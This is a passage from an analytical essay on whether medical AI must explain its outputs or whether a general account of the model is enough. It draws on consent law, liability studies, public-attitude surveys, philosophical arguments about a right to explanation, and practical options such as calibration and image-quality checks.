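The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces much of this law, advised in 2022 that lenders can't avoid giving specific reasons by using a complex algorithm. The bureau has since withdrawn many of its guidance documents on other subjects. In November 2025 it proposed narrowing its rules on lending discrimination, but it did not propose removing the notices. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act itself, so the bureau can't abolish it by changing its guidance.

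No comparable federal rule covers diagnoses. For a risk score based on a patient's record, a hospital could easily copy the lenders' format by listing the four entries that raised the score most. The patient might notice if one was wrong. For a mammogram, a short list could leave out most of what affected the score. The patient could also do less with the reasons than a borrower could, since she can't change her breast tissue before the next scan.

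### What a doctor has to tell her

Patients have a right to information before treatment, whether or not a decision was automated. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the main UK case, the Supreme Court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor should realise that this patient would.

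The ruling did not concern AI, so how it applies to a score is open to interpretation. If the radiologist would have ordered the scan anyway, the woman may not need to hear about the network. If the score was the only reason for the scan, she would probably consider that important. The radiologist could tell her that the image looked normal, that about one in nine women with such a score has cancer, what the scan involves, and that she could wait for her next screening instead. The radiologist could say all this without knowing how the network arrived at 91. If she had breast implants and nobody had tested the network on women with implants, she would need to know that too.

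Blackman and Veerapen found that writers disagree about whether patients must understand the process behind a diagnosis in order to consent. Some argue that they must, and that this includes knowing which features most affected the model's output. They add that explaining a diagnosis can help a patient accept bad news and is a way to treat the patient with dignity. Others reply that consent has always been about risks and benefits, and that doctors don't have to explain how a drug works before prescribing it.

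Blackman and Veerapen side with the second group. They compare an unexplained AI diagnosis with an idiopathic disease (one with no known cause) and with a diagnosis that doctors reach by ruling out everything else. Patients consent to treatment in both cases. The comparison works for consent, but it makes the AI score look easier to explain than it is. A doctor who has ruled out other diseases can tell the patient which tests did so, while a radiologist may be unable to say what led to a score of 91.

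### Can an unexplained score justify treatment?

English courts generally do not find a doctor negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts, if the practice stands up to logical analysis. Relying on an unexplained score could meet this standard if good studies showed that the model was accurate for similar patients. How much evidence a doctor needs would depend on what the doctor does next. An MRI scan carries little risk and may settle the question, so a well-tested score could justify one. Removing a breast on the basis of the score alone would be very hard to defend, because a biopsy can show whether there is cancer.

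Blackman and Veerapen argue that an explanation doesn't help a doctor who has no other information, because the doctor couldn't assess it. That isn't always true, since the area AsymMirai marked could show a radiologist that a high score came from a breast implant.

For *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (2025), Nouis, Uren and Jariwala interviewed about 40 clinicians, administrators and AI developers at one English hospital trust. The clinicians felt ultimately liable for what happened to patients, even when they had relied on AI. They also found it hard to trust black-box models, especially in rare or complex cases.

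Ignoring a score may be legally risky too. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors judging a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. When an AI system had detected the brain bleed, 73% sided with the patient, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed it. The 73% fell to 49% when participants also learned how often the system's alerts were false. The fall was smaller in the lung cancer case and could have been due to chance.

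The participants were online volunteers reading short descriptions, while real jurors would hear from lawyers and expert witnesses. Still, the result suggests that a published false-alarm rate, which is part of a general explanation, could help a radiologist who overrules a score of 91 defend that decision in court.

### What people choose when they can't have both

Sabine van der Veer and colleagues held two citizens' juries in the UK for *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021). Each jury had 18 members of the public and met for five days. The jurors compared three AI systems, the most accurate of which gave no explanation, and voted on which they would prefer in four situations. Two were medical (diagnosing a stroke and matching donated kidneys to patients), and the other two involved job applications and criminal justice.

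The jurors favoured accuracy in both medical situations and considered explanation at least as important in the other two. They chose accuracy mainly because of how much the decisions affected people and because accuracy could make services more efficient. Those who favoured explanation thought it would help people improve their prospects and make bias easier to find. This fits the contrast between a borrower and a patient, since a rejected job applicant can use the reasons to prepare for the next application, while someone having a stroke mostly needs the right diagnosis quickly.

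Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues studied the effect of stakes and scarcity in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. People considered it more important to understand an AI system when its decisions had serious consequences or when it allocated something scarce. But when they had to choose between understanding and accuracy, they put accuracy first in these same situations. The two findings are compatible because people can want both more understanding and more accuracy when a decision matters more, and still be less willing to risk a mistake.

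Other studies have found stronger support for explanation. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025), Felix Busch and colleagues surveyed 13,806 patients in 43 countries. About 70% preferred explainable AI and 73% preferred decisions led by a doctor, even if this made the results slightly less accurate.

In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Thomas Ploug and colleagues asked 1,027 Danish adults to choose repeatedly between imaginary hospital systems, then calculated how much each feature influenced the choices. Of the total influence, 46.8% came from a doctor's responsibility for the final decision, 27.3% from explanation and 14.8% from testing for discrimination, which leaves at most about 11% for accuracy.

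The size of the loss in accuracy may explain much of the disagreement. Busch and colleagues asked about a slight loss, and many people might accept one fewer correct diagnosis in a hundred in exchange for an explanation, but not ten fewer. The weights in the Danish study also depend on how much the imaginary systems differed, since a feature that barely varies will have little effect on people's choices. The jurors' views are better informed than survey answers because they had five days to question experts and discuss the consequences, but there were only 36 jurors.

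In *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (2023), Christopher Robertson and colleagues tested what would persuade people in the US to use AI. They asked 2,675 people to imagine choosing between a human specialist and an AI clinic. In results weighted to match the US population, 47% chose the AI clinic. Hearing from their doctor that the AI was more accurate raised the odds of choosing it by 48%. The doctor's promise to explain the AI's advice and take it into account made no significant difference. Neither did the seriousness of the disease (leukaemia or sleep apnoea).

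Most patients in the international survey wanted a doctor to lead the decision, but under the GDPR a doctor's real involvement usually removes the patient's right to learn how the software reached its result. That makes sense if the doctor can give the reasons instead. However, the radiologist who ordered the scan because of a score of 91 can explain that decision but not how the software produced the score.

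## Can a general account of a model replace reasons for each decision?

A general account can replace reasons for each decision when a hospital is choosing a model, and usually when a patient is deciding whether to accept a test. It can't show whether the model is wrong about a particular patient. Explanations of individual decisions often can't either, because they describe what affected the score, and the doctor may need to know something else, such as that the scan was blurred.

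| Purpose | What a general account supplies | What it leaves out | Do current per-decision methods fill the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to adopt a model | Tested accuracy, known failures, plans for monitoring | Faults that nobody tested for | Partly, if developers study many explanations and check them |
| Catching an error in one patient | The kinds of patient and image on which the model often fails | Whether this output is one of the errors | Sometimes, but not reliably |
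| Letting a patient consent or object | How often a score like hers is right, and what the alternatives are | Mistakes in her own data | Often for patient records, rarely for images |
| Assigning responsibility | Who tested the model and what limits they stated | What happened in this case | Less well than a record of the case does |
| Improving the model | The groups for which it fails | Why it fails for them | Often, if developers confirm the explanation by changing the input |

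### One patient in a table of 10,000

Suppose a model is right for 95% of 10,000 patients, but for only 70% of the 500 who belong to one subgroup.

| Patients | Number | Model right | Model wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | 500 | 350 | 150 | 70% |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 9,150 | 350 | 96.3% |
| All patients | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 95% |

A doctor who knows only the model's overall accuracy expects one error in every 20 patients. In the subgroup, there are six in every 20, so this 5% of patients accounts for 30% of the errors. The developer can correct the doctor's expectation by publishing separate error rates for the subgroup and the other patients, without knowing how the model works.

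Suppose 200 of the other 9,500 patients had blurred scans, and the model was right for only 120 of them. Outside the subgroup, its accuracy is then 60% for blurred scans and 97.1% for sharp ones. A doctor whose patient has a blurred scan would look up "everyone else" and find 96.3%, which is correct for that row as a whole but far too high for this patient.

The developer could add a row for blurred scans, but someone at the hospital would still have to notice that this scan was blurred. The developer also can't keep adding rows, because each group would soon have too few patients to measure accuracy well. Five factors with four levels each make 1,024 groups, so a test of 10,000 patients would have fewer than ten per group on average. If the model is right for seven out of ten patients in a group, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be anything from about 35% to 93%.

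Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, make the same point about hiring. A job applicant can resemble the people in the data on every recorded feature and still differ in an important way that nobody recorded, so average accuracy can't show whether a prediction applies to that applicant.

Giving reasons for every output may not solve the problem of the blurred scan either, because a heat map might highlight the same region on a blurred scan as on a sharp one. The doctor needs to know that the scan is blurred, and can learn this without an explanation of the score by looking at the scan or using a simple check of image quality.

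### Choosing a model and keeping it under review

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that people can trust a model they don't understand if it is reliable and "justifiable". On the account they favour, a model is justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical case for the expected benefits and harms of using it. They distinguish the reasons that moved someone to act from the reasons that make an act right. Post hoc methods are meant to give the first kind for a model but can't, while a justification needs only the second. Similarly, an American appeals judge looks for legal errors in the trial judge's stated reasons without trying to find out what motivated the decision.

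Babic and colleagues argue that understanding a system isn't enough for trust. They imagine a transparent algorithm for allocating donated organs that is fair except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this algorithm would trust it less. But the example also supports transparency, because someone reading the algorithm would spot the rule at once, while a test of its results might miss it if few patients drove such cars.

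In *Putting explainable AI in context*, Theunissen and Browning (2022) think both accuracy scores and post hoc explanations are too narrow. They propose an institutional explanation, which gives doctors grounds to rely on a system by describing the people and procedures behind it. It covers what the designers wanted the system to do, how clinicians influenced the design, how well it works in ordinary practice, and when someone will next audit it. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. A consent form reassures a patient before surgery only because she already trusts the training, licensing and supervision of surgeons. In the same way, an accuracy score or a heat map will reassure a doctor only if there are good grounds to trust the people who produced it.

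Their reading of the pneumonia case shows how a general account can help doctors. A typical post hoc explanation would have given asthma as the main reason for a low predicted risk, which would have puzzled the doctors. It could not have included intensive treatment, because no single entry in the data recorded it. The doctors needed to know that the model predicted deaths among patients who received the usual care for their condition, which is a general fact about the model. However, the researchers in the 1990s learned to ask about treatment only because they could read the asthma rule in a simpler model. An institutional explanation can cover only the faults that its writers already know about.

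An institutional explanation can also go out of date. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, many US hospitals used a model from Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had independently tested it for that purpose. Theunissen and Browning consider this defensible at first, when doctors had little else to go on, but not eight months later, when better studies had appeared and both the virus and the patients had changed. A general account with an audit date might have shown doctors that the case for using the model no longer held, which a list of the factors behind each score would not have done.

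The pulse oximeter is a second example, though it does not involve AI. It estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, and its readings are often too high for people with darker skin. The principle behind the device is well understood, but that did not protect these patients. Researchers exposed the error by comparing the device's readings with measurements from blood samples in patients of different skin colours.

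A company can write a reassuring institutional explanation of a poor product. Regular audits help guard against this, but someone also has to act on what they find. Mukundan and colleagues propose a "Validity Case", in which an institution states exactly what it infers from a model's output, gives the evidence and submits it to independent review. The institution also specifies what will happen if the evidence fails, such as narrower use, withdrawal or a review of past decisions. For example, a good test on photographs of the eye supports the claim that a model can detect diabetic eye disease, but not that a clinic can use the model's result to choose a treatment. A Validity Case is more demanding than a model card because it links each permitted use to its own evidence.

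### Catching the error in front of the doctor

A doctor who has read a good general account still has to decide when to follow the model, and people seem to be bad at using accuracy figures for this. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes an experiment by Ming Yin and colleagues in which participants who were told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, and those told that it was 60% accurate agreed 75% of the time. In another experiment, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time without AI and 53.9% with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases.

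Those experiments did not involve doctors, but professionals can also misuse an accurate system. Buijsman cites a study of 181 recruiters in which those with an 85% accurate system made worse decisions than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort. Someone who thinks validated reliability is enough can best respond by validating the doctor and the model together, as the MASAI screening trial did. Such a trial would show whether patients benefit on average, but not which outputs a doctor should doubt.

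Hildt describes a randomised trial in Copenhagen in which a model analysed emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher, without giving reasons, when it detected a likely cardiac arrest. The model was faster and more sensitive than the dispatchers, yet those who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests. The lack of reasons may have led them to ignore the alerts, but so may poor training or the many false alarms. Nobody has studied which of these mattered, and a dispatcher on an emergency call would have little time to read an explanation.

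Buijsman thinks better explanations would help doctors catch errors, but accepts that the evidence is limited. Most experiments with counterfactuals or lists of important factors found little or no improvement in people's decisions. But the participants did not understand the model any better, so those experiments don't show what a good explanation could do. In a few studies, researchers designed explanations to make the answer easier to check, and people followed fewer wrong answers. Another study gave people a chatbot's answers to reasoning puzzles, with or without explanations. Those who saw only the answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept doing so after it became less accurate.

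The most promising explanations for doctors are therefore those that point to something they can check, such as a test result or a passage in a guideline. This works better for patient records than for images, where the doctor may see nothing unusual in the region that a heat map marks. Even checkable evidence can mislead. Physicians accepted wrong answers from CORA because a citation seemed to support them.

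### Giving a patient something to decide with

Theunissen and Browning describe a friend of one of them whose cancer was gone after a gruelling course of chemotherapy. A prediction system indicated that another round would make the cancer much less likely to return. The doctors pressed the patient to accept, but they could not say how developers had trained the system, which cancers it predicted best, which factors it had used or when anyone had last evaluated it.

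This is a single anecdote, but it shows how much a general account could contribute. Only the question about factors might have needed an answer specific to this patient. The patient was weighing a lower risk of cancer against more months of misery. Knowing how much similar patients benefited, and how certain that estimate was, would have helped more with that decision than a list of tumour measurements.

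Grote also thinks general information about how a model works serves patients better than explanations tailored to them. Patients can get it from a consent form or their doctor, without having to interpret charts and statistical summaries themselves. Some choices don't depend on an explanation. Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts when a patient will die. The patient may not want to know, and explaining the prediction would not make it less upsetting.

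A patient who wants to object to a result needs more than a general account, which will not reveal, for example, that their record wrongly lists a heart attack. A list of the factors behind the score might reveal the mistake, but so would a list of the data the model used. In *What goes into an explanation?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, describes six kinds of explanation. One gives the reasons for a decision, while others cover the data behind it and whom to ask for a human review. A hospital could provide both the data and the contact to the woman whose mammogram scored 91 without knowing why the network gave her that score.

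### After something goes wrong

A general account helps assign responsibility because it records what each party knew. If a developer warned that its model often fails on blurred scans and a hospital used it on one anyway, the hospital bears more of the blame. The developer bears more if it knew about the problem and didn't disclose it.

Investigators also need to know what happened in the particular case. Beaudouin and colleagues argue that accountability depends on being able to trace and audit a decision, which generally requires logs. A log could show whether the doctor saw a warning and what the doctor did next, which a heat map could not.

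Buijsman replies that people can dispute the reasoning behind a decision without disputing the facts, and that they can't do this if nobody knows the reasoning. This is a serious problem when software decides alone, but when a doctor decides, the patient can question the doctor's reasoning, including the decision to rely on the score.

Per-decision explanations are most useful to developers who want to improve a model. The subgroup table shows that the model fails for certain patients, but not whether the cause is a lack of training examples, a different scanner or wrong labels, which would each need a different fix. Developers can examine hundreds of explanations and test them by changing the inputs, and no patient's treatment depends on any one of them. Sometimes the errors alone suggest the cause. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the moon's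 shape and colour made the likely cause obvious.

Developers who know what caused an error may still be unable to fix it. Buijsman notes that they can do little except retrain the network on more or different data. They can sometimes change the internal parts that produce the error, but it is hard to predict how this will affect the rest of the network.

### Do patients have a right to reasons?

Some philosophers think people have a claim to reasons even when a decision is accurate. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases this claim on "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers, plan around their rules and challenge their mistakes. This ability matters most in institutions that people can't realistically avoid. In Washington, D.C., for example, the school system used a complex, secret model to help decide which teachers to fire,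 and the teachers couldn't find anyone to explain its results.

Most of what Vredenburgh asks for is general. Decision-makers should describe their rules in broad terms, give the reasons for them, and tell people what usually leads to a better result. They should also provide experts, free of charge, to help people use this information. They don't normally have to trace how a model produced each output.

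A general description of a system can be enough to reveal its mistakes. The Australian government used software to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The software assumed that each person had earned their yearly income evenly across the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they were out of work and entitled to benefits. Once campaigners had publicised this method, people could recognise the mistake in their own cases without a detailed explanation of each decision.

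Vredenburgh is stricter about high-stakes decisions that impose harms or withhold something people are entitled to. An opaque procedure is then unacceptable if people have no chance to learn how to comply with its rules. That condition fits punishment and welfare better than diagnosis, because people can't choose how their mammograms will look. Patients still have an interest in challenging mistakes, and a second radiologist could serve as the free expert. Vredenburgh's argument therefore gives patients a strong claim to a general account and to help in using it, but not to reasons for every score.

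Critics doubt that self-advocacy can support even a general right to explanation. Cordasco and Véliz (2026, *Journal of Business Ethics*) argue that when nobody can fix the criteria for a decision in advance, requiring explanations that are both true and open to independent checks would make the decision less accurate. They accept that people are sometimes owed a detailed explanation, but for reasons of legality, fairness or trust. Taylor (2023, *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*) argues that it may be impossible to get the explanations people want from automated systems, and suggests judging the systems by their outcomes.

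Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject most versions of the right, including a right to an account of the whole system. They think such explanations are unnecessary, impossible to obtain, or worse than other ways of protecting people. They concede that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare to support a right. The best-known errors in medical models give them some support, since no explanation of an individual decision gave the first warning of any of them. But researchers who rely on other checks will miss any error that only an explanation would expose, so nobody knows how rare these cases are.

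Another argument applies even if patients cannot use the reasons. Behrends, Basl and Grant argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers have "duties of consideration" towards the people they decide about, and that using opaque systems sometimes violates these duties. On this view, a patient who receives a correct diagnosis could still be wronged if nobody had properly considered the case. The best reply is that the duty falls on the doctor, who can fulfil it by examining the patient and treating the score as one piece of evidence. That reply works when a radiologist takes a second look at a mammogram, but not when software clears mammograms without anyone reading them.

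Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, treats making models explicable as a prima facie duty, one that stronger duties can outweigh. This seems the most workable position for medicine. A hospital could use an opaque model if it justified doing so, for example by showing that the model finds more cancers. *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making* takes a similar middle position, combining testing in real clinics with practical, incomplete explanations that help a doctor and patient decide together.

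### Arrangements in between

A hospital can show how confident the model is in each case, as a middle option between providing only a model card and explaining every output. These figures are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that the model is right in about 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. Calibration on average is not enough. In the example of 10,000 patients, a model that reported 95% confidence for everyone would be perfectly calibrated overall but misleading for the subgroup. Doctors also have to pay attention to the figures, which the clinicians in the 2024 melanoma study did not seem to do.

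Warnings about unusual inputs would address the blurred scan. Suppose a quality check catches 160 of the 200 blurred scans and wrongly flags 196 of the 9,800 sharp ones. Staff would have to recheck 356 scans. If the model's errors are spread evenly among the blurred scans, the check would catch 64 of the 80 that the model got wrong. The extra work can be considerable where conditions are poor. In Thailand, the eye-disease model could not grade poorly lit photographs and became a burden to the nurses who had to use it. A quality check also doesn't help patients whose data look normal, such as the pneumonia patients with asthma.

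Explaining only the cases in which doctor and model disagree would save a lot of reading time. If the doctor is right about 90% of patients, the model about 95%, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on a yes-or-no diagnosis for 1,400 of 10,000 patients. Those cases include 450 of the model's 500 errors. Real errors overlap more. In the Copenhagen trial, the dispatchers and the model tended to miss the same patients, and such cases would get no explanation. The doctor would also have to record a diagnosis before seeing the model's, since a doctor who adopts the model's answer will never disagree with it. Explanations on request are even easier to provide, but a doctor convinced by a wrong answer is unlikely to ask for one.

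Another arrangement uses interpretable rules for easy cases and refers the hard ones, as in the kidney-allocation study, where the average loss of accuracy was small. Buijsman describes a health insurer whose AI system approves claims with high scores, while employees decide the rest without AI. People whose claims the system approves don't need a reason, and an employee can explain every refusal. Diagnosis has no equally safe outcome to automate, because a missed cancer and a false alarm can both harm a patient. A hospital that copied the insurer would have to keep checking a sample of the scans its software cleared.

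Buijsman prefers to give opaque models tasks that leave doctors able to explain the final decision. One sepsis system suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the uncertainty. The doctor then decides from the test results and can explain the diagnosis without mentioning the AI. In a Swedish breast screening study, a radiologist and an AI system read each mammogram independently, and a flag from either could lead to further assessment. This saved work and found more cancers. Buijsman counts it as a success because the final diagnosis did not depend on the AI. The decision to investigate sometimes did, however, since some women had further assessment only because of an unexplained AI flag.

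A doctor using the sepsis system can explain the results of every test it suggested but may never think of one it left out. Buijsman's solution assumes that clinicians keep the skill to judge which tests a patient needs. A hospital could check this by sometimes asking them to choose tests before they see the system's suggestions.
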